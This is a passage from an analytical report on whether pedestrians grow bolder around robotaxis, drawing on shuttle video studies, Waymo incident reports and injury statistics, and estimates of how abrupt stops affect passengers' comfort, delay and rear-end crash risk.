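A typical cut-in seems to have been mild for the passengers. Over the next two seconds, the Waymo slowed by a median of 2.4 kilometers per hour, compared with 1.4 for human-driven vehicles. The Waymo's average deceleration was therefore about 0.3 meters per second squared, far less than in hard braking.

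### Automated shuttles on video

Fixed cameras avoid some of these problems because they film every vehicle from the same position. For *Comparative Conflict Analysis between Autonomous and Human-Operated Vehicles with Pedestrians*, Avignone, Bassani and colleagues mounted cameras on a pole almost 11 meters high beside a crosswalk without signals, near a hospital in an Italian city, where an automated shuttle shared the road with ordinary traffic. In 24 hours of video spread over eight days, they found 33 encounters between pedestrians and the shuttle and 135 between pedestrians and human-driven vehicles.

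The shuttle yielded every time, while human drivers failed to yield in 20% of encounters. Pedestrians stopped for more than a second in 12% of encounters with the shuttle and 24% of those with human drivers. Avignone and colleagues conclude that the shuttle's predictable behavior made people more confident.

People hesitated less in front of the vehicle that always yielded, which is close to what the third link of the feedback loop predicts. But 12% of 33 encounters is only four, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Pedestrians may also have stopped because a driver was not letting them cross. Drivers failed to yield about 27 times, which could account for most of the roughly 32 long stops. In that case, people were responding to what each vehicle did rather than to any expectation about automated vehicles.

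The extra confidence did not lead to closer calls. The shortest time to collision in an encounter averaged 3.7 seconds for the shuttle and 2.9 for human-driven vehicles, though the two distributions did not differ significantly. The shuttle had no encounters below 1.5 seconds, the researchers' threshold for a serious conflict. Pedestrians had the right of way at this crosswalk, so any boldness the shuttle encouraged was legal. The shuttle did delay traffic, because it waited until the crosswalk was completely clear.

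A larger set of encounters comes from two earlier trials. Madigan, Nordhoff and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding interactions between Automated Road Transport Systems and other road users*, analyzed about 23 hours of video from cameras on automated shuttles in La Rochelle, France, in 2015 and Trikala, Greece, in 2016. The shuttles traveled at 7 to 14 kilometers per hour. The researchers noted each time someone entered the shuttle's path within about 5 meters, changed course because of it or stopped for it. They sorted 516 of these interactions into five types:

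| | La Rochelle | Trikala |
|---|---|---|
| Passed alongside the shuttle | 140 | 85 |
| Crossed ahead of it | 61 | 125 |
| Changed course | 27 | 36 |
| Stopped to let it pass | 15 | 22 |
| Tested it | 2 | 3 |

People crossed ahead of the shuttles five times as often as they stopped for them. This is weak evidence about the effect of automation without a count for ordinary vehicles on the same streets, because people may treat anything moving at bicycle speed the same way. Pedestrians also stopped for the shuttle nine times at zebra crossings in Trikala, where they should have had priority. That was about three times as often as Madigan and colleagues would have expected if location made no difference.

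In the five tests, two middle-aged men in Trikala jumped out to see whether the shuttle would stop, and two teenage boys in La Rochelle ran back and forth in front of it, among other cases. People tested the shuttles about once in every 100 interactions, or once every four to five hours. Madigan and colleagues point out that many people were meeting the shuttles for the first or second time. Testing could become rarer as the novelty fades, or more common once people know that the shuttle stops.

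The researchers also identified 14 near misses, or about one every hour and 40 minutes. Most do not look like attempts to exploit the shuttle. In one, a woman was standing in its lane with her back to it and jumped aside when she noticed it. Five happened at pedestrian crossings in Trikala, where the shuttle had priority at intersections and did not have to obey the traffic lights. Madigan and colleagues think people at one of these crossings believed they had the right of way and became unsure when the shuttle did not come to a complete stop. Confusion about who goes first can therefore cause near misses that could be mistaken for boldness in a table of results.

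In the bystander experiments described earlier, other pedestrians usually encouraged people to cross. In La Rochelle, however, people walking alone crossed ahead of the shuttle more often than expected, and people in groups less often. There was no such difference in Trikala. Madigan and colleagues suggest that groups in La Rochelle's shared space may have avoided the shuttle's route altogether.

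### Stops that nobody caused

Video suggests that some abrupt stops by automated vehicles have causes other than people walking in front of them. In *How automated shuttles handle regular urban traffic?*, Pokorny, Skender and Bjørnskau (2021) summarize several Norwegian trials in which they filmed shuttles from outside. They saw road users who failed to give way to the shuttles or overtook them dangerously, but they also list the shuttles' unexpected and abrupt stops as a separate risk.

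In *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) describe earlier research, based on social media videos, that identified a "halting problem" in which self-driving cars often stop for no apparent reason. Other road users then can't tell whether the car is yielding to them. Sometimes the car moves off just as they do, and both stop again. The videos can't show how common this is, because people probably tend to post the strangest moments.

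Stops that no pedestrian caused complicate the feedback loop in two ways. Including them in a count of abrupt stops overstates the effect of jaywalking. And a pedestrian who has seen a car halt for no reason and then set off again may learn that the car is unpredictable and stay on the curb. Brown and colleagues saw something similar in their study of cleaning robots at a European airport, where a robot's sudden stop could make passersby stop too, unsure whether to go or wait.

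### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have recorded how people cross the same streets before and after robotaxis became common. Comparing how people cross in front of automated and human-driven cars on the same day is not an adequate substitute, because habits formed around one kind of car may carry over to the other. If years of living with robotaxis made a neighborhood's residents bolder in front of every car, a researcher making this comparison would find no difference and might conclude that robotaxis had changed nothing.

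A before-and-after study would need to count the people who waited as well as those who crossed, and to measure the gaps in traffic that people accepted. It would also need similar streets without robotaxis for comparison, since jaywalking can rise or fall for unrelated reasons, such as a change in policing. Researchers would need to observe nearly 4,000 people in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share who jaywalk from 10% to 12%, assuming that each person decides independently. A busy corner could supply that many in a few days, but a convincing study would need many corners, because jaywalking habits differ from one to another.

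Footage from before robotaxis became common is harder to get, because nobody can now film it in central San Francisco. Old recordings might fill the gap. Alhuraish and colleagues used clips from 2021 or earlier, some of them from San Francisco, where Waymo's cars still drive. Waymo may already have the data to test whether pedestrians leave its cars less room than they used to.

Researchers can also test part of the loop in a city that persuades its human drivers to yield more often. Xi'an, China, has pressed drivers to yield to pedestrians since 2017. For *Analysis of The Characteristics of Pedestrian Crossing Behavior*, Fan collected more than 1,500 sets of observations at traffic lights there to examine changes over several years. Such a campaign affects every car, so pedestrians don't have to recognize a particular kind of vehicle before relying on it to stop. Studying it can help show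 whether people grow bolder when drivers become more considerate, though even a considerate driver is less certain to stop than a robotaxi.

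## Reports from cities where robotaxis operate

A few published accounts describe people deliberately stepping in front of robotaxis. Most of these people were testing the car or harassing its passenger, and none of the accounts clearly documents someone jaywalking to save time because they expected a robotaxi to stop. Robotaxis in these cities also do not always yield. At one San Francisco crosswalk, Waymo's cars mostly drove past a pedestrian waiting to cross, and a year later the company said it had been trying to make its cars more assertive.

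### People who stepped in front of robotaxis

In January 2018, Josh Elman, a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock, was taking out his trash in California when a self-driving Waymo minivan approached. He ran toward it and then tweeted about the encounter. Hawkins notes in *For the love of god, don’t play chicken with the self-driving cars* that Elman may not have been testing whether the van would stop. Even if he was, nothing in the account suggests that he wanted to cross the street.

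In Forrester's *Autonomous Vehicles*, a San Francisco resident describes trying to open driverless cars' doors, peering inside and stepping toward the cars while they were moving, to see what might happen. The resident also likes that the cars don't beep at jaywalkers. Human drivers' horns make jaywalking unpleasant even when it is safe, so a driverless car that doesn't beep removes some of the embarrassment as well as some of the danger.

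Other people have exploited the car's yielding to harass its passenger. In October 2024, two pedestrians stopped a Waymo by standing in its path and demanded the phone number of the woman inside, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). Like jaywalkers, they relied on the car not to push past them, but they wanted to trap her rather than cross the street. People who block robotaxis in protest also intend the delay, which is only a side effect of jaywalking.

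Few people want to harass a stranger or keep testing a familiar car, but saving time gives almost everyone a daily reason to step in front of one. Saving time is therefore the only one of these motives likely to produce a citywide habit.

The most vivid account of jaywalking for convenience is hypothetical. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* describes an imagined scene in Phoenix in which a man carrying an iced coffee crosses against the signal, directly in front of a Waymo, because he knows it will stop. The newsletter also claims that Phoenix is "already seeing edge cases" in which people exploit the cars, but it does not describe any.

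The closest thing to a real example is an anonymous comment under Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*. The commenter saw a Waymo with passengers waiting at a three-way stop while a stream of people crossed to a parking garage. Five or six cars were stuck for at least five minutes, and the commenter blamed the crowd for not letting the cars through. Others replied that the pedestrians had the right of way and that such a busy crossing needed better traffic control than a stop sign.

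The crowd could have held up the Waymo without exploiting it. By the earlier waiting-time formula, a car that needs a five-second gap waits five minutes on average when about 70 people a minute arrive at random, a plausible rate after a concert or a game. A patient human driver would have waited just as long, but an impatient one might have edged forward until someone let the car through.

Of these four incidents, only the one at the stop sign may have involved people who were simply trying to get somewhere, and they were probably crossing legally. Three of the four became known because a participant or witness posted about them, and the harassment case was reported in a newspaper. No regulator or robotaxi company appears to have published a count of such incidents.

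### What a few cases can show

One reliable case is enough to show that something happens, so we know that some people step toward moving robotaxis and that some use a robotaxi's caution to trap its passenger. But a few cases can't show how common this is. If a pedestrian had exploited the car on one in 1,000 of Waymo's driverless rides in California in September 2026, it would have happened about 50 times a day. Almost nobody would have reported it, because a pedestrian who crosses safely has nothing to complain about and a passenger who loses five seconds may not notice.

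Counting published cases year by year would not show whether the behavior is growing. A larger fleet produces more incidents even if each car has no more than before. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars keep encountering unfamiliar situations as the service expands. However, incidents become less newsworthy as the cars become familiar. A man running at a self-driving minivan was news in 2018, but a reporter in San Francisco might now ignore a similar incident.

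A San Francisco reader named John S. similarly objected in Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026) that anecdotes about Waymo's problems lack context without a rate per ride or per mile to compare with human drivers'. Axios published stories from five readers, and none described a pedestrian taking advantage of a car. One described a Waymo that would not drive through a windblown plastic bag and held up traffic for a whole light cycle.

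Anecdotes that suggest the opposite have the same weakness. A reporter for Tech Brew (2023) took five Waymo rides in San Francisco in June 2023 and saw pedestrians and drivers keep their distance from the car, apparently unsure whether it would slow for a crosswalk. As in the French survey, they may have been cautious only because the technology was unfamiliar.

### A crosswalk where Waymo's cars often did not stop

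In December 2024, Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist for the Washington Post, reported that Waymo's cars often failed to yield to him at a marked crosswalk near his home in San Francisco. According to *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024), Fowler recorded more than a dozen such failures in a week. He would step into the crosswalk, look at the approaching car and wait to see whether it stopped. Some cars passed him even when he was stuck on a small median halfway across.

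In a video quoted by Slashdot, Fowler said he had tried to cross in front of Waymos at one crosswalk more than 20 times, and they had stopped about three times in ten. Neither the amount of traffic, nor a second pedestrian, nor putting a foot in the road made a consistent difference. If he made exactly 20 attempts and the cars stopped six times, the true rate at that crosswalk could plausibly be from 12% to 54%, and the rate elsewhere could be very different. Fowler wrote that some friends found the cars too careful on quiet streets, while other people found them too aggressive around schools.

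The road has a speed limit of 35 miles per hour. Pixel Envy's *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk* observes that many human drivers in the footage did not stop either. Fowler did not report how often they stopped, so his test doesn't establish whether the Waymos stopped more or less often than human drivers.

Waymo told Fowler that its cars look for signs that a pedestrian intends to cross, including forward motion, and consider the speed and distance of other vehicles. A car might not stop if vehicles in the next lane aren't yielding. Waymo did not admit breaking any law but acknowledged that its cars could interact better with pedestrians. Fowler replied that California law requires cars to stop for people in a crosswalk, whatever the software predicts. Phil Koopman, who studies automated-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, agreed that the cars should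 stop and thought that stopping conspicuously might encourage human drivers to stop too.

Fowler also found that he could make a car stop by darting into the street, though he did not say how often he tried this. Waymo's explanation helps make sense of the finding. The software seems to have predicted that he would cross when he ran into the road, but not necessarily when he stood with one foot in it.

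A car that drives this way could encourage bold crossing more than one that yields to everybody. A pedestrian who would have waited at the curb for the car to slow may learn that she has to step out to make it stop. The car would also have to brake harder. At 35 miles per hour, it must decelerate at about 2 meters per second squared to stop for someone four seconds ahead of it, but at nearly 4 meters per second squared for someone who darts out two seconds ahead.

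People might instead learn that robotaxis don't stop. Someone who watches seven out of ten drive past may decide to wait for a gap. Fowler wrote that the experience had taught his family that the safest place around an automated vehicle is inside it.

Other evidence suggests that Fowler's crosswalk was not unique. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarizes a CNN investigation that documented hundreds of incidents involving Waymo cars, including alleged failures to yield to pedestrians. San Franciscans reported close calls with schoolchildren, crossing guards and people in wheelchairs. CNN drew on government records, police reports, lawsuits, complaints to cities and videos on social media. Waymo responded that the incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. These sources can show that the cars sometimes fail to yield, but they are a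 poor guide to how often, because people rarely report cars that stop for them.

These failures weaken the feedback loop less than they might seem to, because a robotaxi can often drive past people who are waiting and still brake for almost anyone who steps into its path. Under the stepping-out rule, a bold pedestrian cares only whether the car stops once she is in the road.

### Waymo's more assertive driving

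*Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), a December article in the Wall Street Journal, described a broader change in how the cars drive. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, because overly passive cars become disruptive.

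An operator whose cars give way too often is supposed to respond in this way, so there is some support for the last step of the feedback loop. But Ludwick's example was a delivery truck blocking the lane, which Waymo's cars will now pass even if they have to cross a double yellow line, and he did not blame jaywalkers. Jennifer Jeffries, a frequent rider, used to avoid taking Waymos downtown and once spent several minutes stuck behind a double-parked car. She now thinks they maneuver at least as well as an Uber driver. Waymo could have made these changes even if no pedestrian had ever exploited its cars.

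Peter Norton, a transportation researcher at the University of Virginia, argues in KCRW's *Waymo* that robotaxi companies must choose between making their cars as quick as human drivers and making them slow and safe. He says a company can achieve a good safety record with a car that is too cautious to get anyone anywhere in a reasonable time.

Bindley does describe one encounter with a pedestrian, Marc Schreiber, who crossed in front of a Waymo at a crosswalk. The car began to accelerate as soon as he had passed its front, which surprised him. It had let him go first, but it didn't wait for him to reach the other side, whereas the Italian shuttle described earlier would have.

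That kind of assertiveness saves time without putting the pedestrian in the car's path. At the walking speed in the entry game, she crosses each lane in about 2.7 seconds. On a four-lane street, a car in the first lane she crosses could leave up to eight seconds earlier if it waited for her to clear only that lane instead of the whole street. She would still have as much reason to expect the next car to stop.

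Pedestrians may see it differently, however. Schreiber next thought that Waymo had programmed its cars to drive more aggressively. If enough people think the same, they may become more careful around the cars, even if the software brakes just as reliably as before for someone in the road.

The change also makes older evidence, such as Alhuraish and colleagues' lane-change clips, less useful, because drivers and pedestrians may treat today's cars differently.

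### Collisions and near misses

On the morning of January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), relies on video from the Waymo and a school security camera. The girl got out of the last of five vehicles lined up at a stop sign, walked to the front of it, and crossed quickly mid-block, passing behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo was coming the other way at 17 miles per hour in a 25-mile-per-hour school zone. It braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the curb with minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

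Waymo said the car had slowed to less than 6 miles per hour before the impact, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. The company also cited its own peer-reviewed model, which estimated that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour. A car at 6 miles per hour has less than a fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 14, so if the estimate is right, the software probably prevented a worse injury. But the comparison depends on the reaction time the model assumes for the human driver, and it assumes that the driver was going as fast as the robotaxi before braking. Billy Riggs, who studies automated vehicles at the University of San Francisco, noted that many human drivers exceed the speed limit in school zones and that the collision would have been much more severe at a higher speed.

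If the car braked at 8 meters per second squared, close to the limit on dry pavement, it would have needed about 3.2 meters to slow from 17 to 6 miles per hour. It would have stopped with less than half a meter more of braking.

The safety board's account doesn't suggest that the girl noticed the Waymo or expected it to stop, so this is not a case of exploitation. But it shows the danger of relying on a car that always tries to stop. A jaywalker who trusts robotaxis and steps out from behind a parked van gives the car just as little time to react. A real pedestrian, unlike the one in the entry game, may also not see the car or may misjudge its distance.

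This was the second time a Waymo had made contact with a child, according to federal records cited by KQED. The most notorious collision between a robotaxi and a pedestrian happened in 2023, when a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi from another company, Cruise. The robotaxi struck and dragged the pedestrian, and California suspended Cruise's driverless permits.

A near miss in San Francisco is harder to assess because the people involved disagree about it. Maxwell (2026), in *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley*, recounts what Ben Fisher told the San Francisco Chronicle. On August 28, 2026, Fisher was crossing Sanchez Street with his two-year-old daughter when she fell. A Waymo that had been waiting at a stop sign began to move into the intersection. Fisher rushed forward with her stroller to get between the car and the child, and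 the car stopped about 13 feet (4 meters) away. He said she "could have very easily been killed".

Waymo said that the car had detected both of them and had already stopped before Fisher pushed the stroller in front of it. Waymo's recordings could help show whether the car would have stopped without him. The 4-meter distance can't show that, because the car could have ended up that far away whichever account is true.

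Whichever account is right, Fisher did not trust the robotaxi with his daughter's life. He said the car had displayed a signal that it was yielding to pedestrians, but he did not wait to find out whether it would, even though robotaxis had carried paying passengers in that city for years. A father protecting a child may demand far more certainty than a commuter running late, so the same city could contain both people who exploit robotaxis and people who fear them.

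### Pedestrian injury rates

Robotaxis' overall record is much better than these cases might suggest. The latest figures, from Waymo, compare its cars with human drivers in the Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta areas. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had been in seven crashes that injured a pedestrian. Waymo calculates that average human drivers would have had 93 such crashes over the same distance in those areas, so its cars had 93% fewer. Both counts include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

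Chance alone is very unlikely to explain the difference between seven crashes and the 93 expected, even though seven is a small number. Assuming the expected figure is exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 84% to 97%.

The comparison with human drivers is less certain than the count of Waymo's crashes. Companies must report any crash of a driverless car in which someone alleges an injury, but many human drivers never report theirs to the police. Waymo adjusts the human figures upward, using a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. The result doesn't depend much on this adjustment. Without it, human drivers would have had about 63 pedestrian injury crashes, and Waymo would still have had 89% fewer.

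Waymo also gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It can't make the same adjustment for time of day because it lacks hourly figures for how much people drive. According to Quartz (2026), analysts also consider the comparison limited because the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the cars are being compared with current traffic, not a sober, attentive driver.

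The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organization funded by insurers, independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers reviewed each crash report, removed duplicates and incidents that weren't crashes, and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

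| Who calculated the rate | Driverless miles | Waymo compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| IIHS | About 50 million | 81% fewer injury crashes of all kinds |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | 82% fewer injury crashes of all kinds |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | 93% fewer pedestrian injury crashes |

IIHS's and Waymo's figures for injury crashes of all kinds agree closely, which makes Waymo's other figures more credible, but IIHS did not publish a separate rate for pedestrians. Its data also end before most of the reports of more assertive driving. In San Francisco, where pedestrians meet robotaxis most often, Waymo's advantage in police-reportable crashes was 35%, compared with 68% overall.

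One expert interviewed by Northeastern University (2025) accepted that Waymo's cars seemed no deadlier than human drivers but called it "a leap to say they're safer than humans". That was reasonable for deaths, which are so rare that even a large fleet takes years to establish a rate. It is harder to defend for pedestrian injuries, given the figures now available.

A low injury rate doesn't show how safe it is to step out in front of a robotaxi. Waymo's figures imply one pedestrian injury crash every 39 million miles. If its cars yield to a pedestrian more than once every 39 miles, fewer than one encounter in a million ends in an injury, which is below the risk the hurried pedestrian would accept. But the same calculation makes human drivers look nearly as safe. They would have one such crash about every 2.9 million miles, so their risk would also be below one in a million if they met a pedestrian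 more than once every 2.9 miles.

People hesitate to step out in front of human drivers, which is partly why so few get hurt. Injury rates therefore depend on how carefully people cross as well as how well cars stop. Someone who is no longer careful around robotaxis faces a higher risk than average, especially if she gives the car only a second or two to react.

For the same reason, the rates are a poor test of whether people are growing bolder. An earlier Waymo analysis of 56.7 million miles found 92% fewer pedestrian injury crashes, almost the same as the latest figure. A large increase in reckless crossing might have reduced that advantage. But the latest total includes most or all of the earlier miles, which would partly hide a recent change. The injury count also excludes cases where a robotaxi brakes in time for a jaywalker.

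## What abrupt stops cost the passengers

When a robotaxi brakes in time for a jaywalker, nobody is hit, but the people inside feel the stop.

By the stopping-distance formula given earlier, *v*²/2*a*, a car at 25 miles per hour (11.2 meters per second) needs about 31 meters at a gentle 2 meters per second squared and about 8 meters in an emergency stop at 8. Turning the formula around gives the braking that a pedestrian forces on the car by stepping out at a given distance:

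| Distance ahead of the car | Deceleration needed at 25 mph | Deceleration needed at 35 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 1.6 m/s² | 3.1 m/s² |
| 30 m | 2.1 m/s² | 4.1 m/s² |
| 20 m | 3.1 m/s² | 6.1 m/s² |
| 15 m | 4.2 m/s² | 8.2 m/s² |
| 8 m | 7.8 m/s² | More than tires can deliver |

If the brakes take half a second to engage, a car going 25 miles per hour travels 5.6 of the 15 meters before it starts to slow, and the required deceleration rises from 4.2 to 6.6 meters per second squared.

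The car tries to yield in every row, but the stop is abrupt only at the shorter distances. At 25 miles per hour, stopping for someone 40 meters ahead would feel like an ordinary stop at a traffic light.

### How much braking passengers find comfortable

Comfort researchers measure both deceleration and jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes. Stamping on the brake produces high jerk, and the passengers' heads pitch forward.

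*User evaluation of comfortable deceleration profiles for highly automated driving* (Horn, Rossner and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which people liked gentle stops, with decelerations that peaked at 0.5 to 1.3 meters per second squared. In the paper's own experiment, 36 people rode around a closed track in Germany in an automated Volkswagen Golf. The car braked for curves, speed-limit signs and stop signs, with peaks of 1.0 or 1.5 meters per second squared, and the participants rated all of its braking patterns positively.

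Ordinary city driving is rarely much harsher than the hardest stops on the German track. De Winkel, Irmak and colleagues (2023) recorded urban driving in The Hague for *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles* and found that the 99th percentile of acceleration was 2.2 m/s². Someone who steps out 15 meters ahead of a car at 25 miles per hour forces it to brake nearly three times as hard as in those track stops and almost twice as hard as the 99th percentile in The Hague.

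Other published limits are looser, partly because they serve other purposes. *Impact analysis of cooperative perception on the performance of automated driving* simulates roundabouts and counts anything below 2 as comfortable. De Winkel and colleagues note that an international standard for adaptive cruise control allows braking of 3.5 to 5, depending on speed, but gives no evidence for those values. Rothenhäusler et al. (2026), in *Comfort by Construction*, vary their limits by driving style and allow harder braking than acceleration because people tolerate it better.

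People sometimes prefer firmer braking. Horn and colleagues describe an earlier test in which people disliked a gradual slowdown whose deceleration peaked at 0.81 and preferred a steadier one that peaked at 1.35. The participants thought the gentler one began too soon. This could limit how much a company gains by making its cars slow earlier for people near the curb.

*Influence of Pedestrian Collision Warning Systems on Driver Behavior* (2021) treats jerk of up to 1 meter per second cubed as comfortable, up to 2 as acceptable and anything higher as unsafe. *Toward a Holistic Multi-Criteria Trajectory Evaluation Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2025) sets its comfort limit at 0.9. An abrupt stop can't stay within these limits. For example, a car that is traveling at 25 miles per hour and increases its braking at a steady rate needs a jerk of at least 5.5 to stop within 15 meters.

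Whether passengers mind the jerk itself is less clear. De Winkel and colleagues put 23 people in the front half of a Toyota Yaris mounted on a moving platform. They kept their eyes closed and rated 136 short pulses of motion, with accelerations of up to 2 and jerks of up to 15. Discomfort rose with acceleration, but pulses with higher jerk felt more comfortable, probably because a pulse that reaches the same peak faster also ends sooner. Horn and colleagues cite other studies in which jerk affected comfort more than acceleration did, including one in which passengers disliked a rapid jerk that lasted two seconds at the start of braking. A stop for someone 15 meters ahead lasts about 2.7 seconds, longer than any of the pulses on the platform, so De Winkel's result may not apply to it.

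None of these experiments exposed anyone to an acceleration of more than 2 meters per second squared. They show that a stop for a nearby jaywalker is far outside the comfortable range, but not how much passengers would dislike it or whether a few such stops would make them switch to another service.

### The same stop seen from the seat and the curb

The most direct comparison of passengers and pedestrians is *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles*, from the University of Alcalá in Spain. Izquierdo and colleagues recruited 32 people in pairs. One member of each pair rode in a real automated car while the other walked up to a crosswalk in front of it, and then they swapped roles. A backup driver sat hidden behind the sun visor but did not intervene.

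The car approached at 30 kilometers per hour and began braking either 40 or 20 meters before its stopping point. Braking early required a deceleration of 0.86 meters per second squared, and braking late required 1.73. The pedestrian stood facing away from the road, turned around on a signal and decided when to cross. The car stopped in all four main trials, whether or not the pedestrian crossed. The researchers did not tell participants this, and they began with a trial meant to suggest that the car might not yield.

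Participants rated the braking on a seven-point scale from "too conservative" to "too aggressive", with "adequate" in the middle. Without any displays, the 32 people answered as follows:

| | Conservative | Adequate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stop, as passenger | 12 | 20 | 0 |
| Early stop, as pedestrian | 18 | 14 | 0 |
| Late stop, as passenger | 1 | 7 | 24 |
| Late stop, as pedestrian | 0 | 21 | 11 |

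Three-quarters of participants found the late stop aggressive as passengers, compared with about a third as pedestrians. The stop was the same, so the difference comes from where they were. A passenger feels the braking, while a pedestrian only sees the car slow down and may be glad that it did.

The late stop at Alcalá was mild. Braking that gently from 25 miles per hour, a car would need 36 meters to stop, and it would have to brake 2.4 times as hard for someone who stepped out 15 meters ahead. The Alcalá stop was also only slightly harder than the hardest braking on the German track, which passengers liked. But the German car built up its braking gradually, showed upcoming maneuvers on the dashboard and had nobody in front of it. The Alcalá passengers were heading toward a person on foot, and they may have called the stop aggressive partly because the car seemed to brake late. If so, a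 stop for a jaywalker could feel worse than an equally hard stop for a red light.

In the other two trials, the car used displays. A strip of lights on the front bumper shone red while the car was cruising and green once it began to slow. Inside, a screen showed the pedestrian in a red box while a voice announced "pedestrian detected". The number of people who reported "a lot of" or "total" confidence in the car changed as follows:

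| | Without displays | With displays |
|---|---|---|
| Early stop, as passenger | 21 | 25 |
| Early stop, as pedestrian | 15 | 26 |
| Late stop, as passenger | 8 | 16 |
| Late stop, as pedestrian | 10 | 17 |

Confidence rose significantly in every case except among passengers during the early stop, most of whom were confident already. For the late stop, knowing that the car had seen the pedestrian reassured passengers even though the braking was just as hard. But almost as many still called it aggressive (21, compared with 24 without the announcement). An announcement may therefore make a hard stop less alarming without making it much more comfortable.

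Pedestrians' behavior changed less than their ratings did. When the car braked early, they entered the lane while it was farther away, and the lights increased that distance. When the car braked late, the lights did not significantly change when they crossed, though people said they felt more confident. Izquierdo and colleagues conclude that the car's movement influenced the decision to cross more than the lights did.

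The small track experiment by Chen and colleagues suggested that riding in these cars makes people bolder on foot. In the Alcalá experiment, however, people who had ridden first crossed no differently from those who had not. By the end, 24 of the 32 participants were more confident about dealing with an automated car as a pedestrian, and only one was less confident.

*Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles* (Bellet, Laurent and colleagues, 2022) reports a simulator experiment in which 40 people rated the safety of an automated car's stops from 0 to 100, once as pedestrians in virtual reality and once as passengers in a moving cabin. Ordinary stops that ended 5 meters from the pedestrian scored above 80 from both positions. A much harsher emergency stop, which took only 8 meters and ended 2 meters from the pedestrian, scored 31 among passengers.

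Half of the participants were older, with an average age of 67.5. When the car made an emergency stop 5 meters away, they rated it 67 as pedestrians and 36 points lower as passengers. Younger participants rated it similarly in both roles. Bellet and colleagues think that older pedestrians have trouble seeing how abruptly a car is braking. Participants rated safety rather than comfort, and the cabin could reproduce only limited motion. But together with the Alcalá results, the ratings suggest that pedestrians who force a hard stop may not realize how it feels inside the car, in which case concern for the passengers would do little to deter them.

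### Motion sickness and falls

Motion sickness depends more on repeated stops than on harsh ones. De Winkel and colleagues distinguish the sudden discomfort of a single pulse from the sickness that prolonged slow movements cause. People are especially prone to sickness when a vehicle speeds up and slows down in a cycle of about 2 to 10 seconds.

Many robotaxi passengers may be susceptible to motion sickness, since they are free to read or use their phones. Before their test drives, Horn and colleagues asked participants how quickly they usually felt sick while reading or using a phone in a car. Eleven of the 36 reported symptoms after 15 minutes in stop-and-go traffic, and 15 reported them within five minutes on curved roads. Ten stops for jaywalkers in a 15-minute ride would be 90 seconds apart on average, much less frequent than the motion most likely to cause sickness. A car that kept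 slowing and speeding up along a crowded block could be more sickening, even if it never braked hard.

A hard stop can also throw a passenger who isn't wearing a seat belt. In February 2020, an automated shuttle in Columbus, Ohio, stopped suddenly from 7.1 miles per hour. One of the two passengers slid from her seat to the floor and sought medical attention, according to Smart Columbus' *Connected Electric Autonomous Vehicles (CEAV)* (2024). The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) then barred 16 shuttles made by the same company, EasyMile, from carrying passengers in 10 states, Insurance Journal (2020) reported.

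No pedestrian was involved. EasyMile traced the stop to a slight deviation in the steering, which required the shuttle to halt under its safety rules. The company agreed to install seat belts, put up more signs and play a recorded warning about sudden stops. The case shows that even a very slow vehicle can injure an unbelted rider by stopping. Robotaxis have seat belts, so passengers who wear them face less danger from the same stop.

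### How much time a stop costs

A car loses time while braking, waiting and speeding up again. If it brakes from speed *v* at a rate *a*, waits *w* seconds and accelerates back to *v* at a rate *r*, its delay compared with driving straight through is

*v*/2*a* + *w* + *v*/2*r*

Suppose a car traveling at 25 miles per hour brakes to a stop at 2 meters per second squared, waits 5 seconds and accelerates back to 25 at 1.5 meters per second squared. It loses 2.8 seconds while braking, 5 while waiting and 3.7 while speeding up, or about 11.5 seconds in all. Ten such stops would add almost two minutes to a ride.

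An emergency stop at 8 meters per second squared delays the car by only about 9.4 seconds, because the car keeps its speed for longer. A company that makes its cars brake earlier therefore gives passengers a more comfortable but slightly slower trip. Avoiding a full stop saves much more time. Slowing from 25 to 10 miles per hour and speeding up again at the same gentle rates delays the car by only about 2.3 seconds.

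A trip's total delay may be larger or smaller than the sum of the delays at each stop. A car that loses 11 seconds may spend 11 fewer at the next red light, or it may miss a green light and lose another minute. The wait can also be far longer than five seconds if people keep arriving at a busy crosswalk or if someone deliberately blocks the car.

### Crashes from behind

A hard stop also puts passengers at risk from the vehicle behind them. Suppose a human driver is following a robotaxi at 25 miles per hour, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 meters per second squared. To avoid a collision, the driver needs this much room:

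| Robotaxi's deceleration | Gap needed behind it |
|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 3 m |
| 4.2 m/s² | 12 m |
| 8 m/s² | 19 m |

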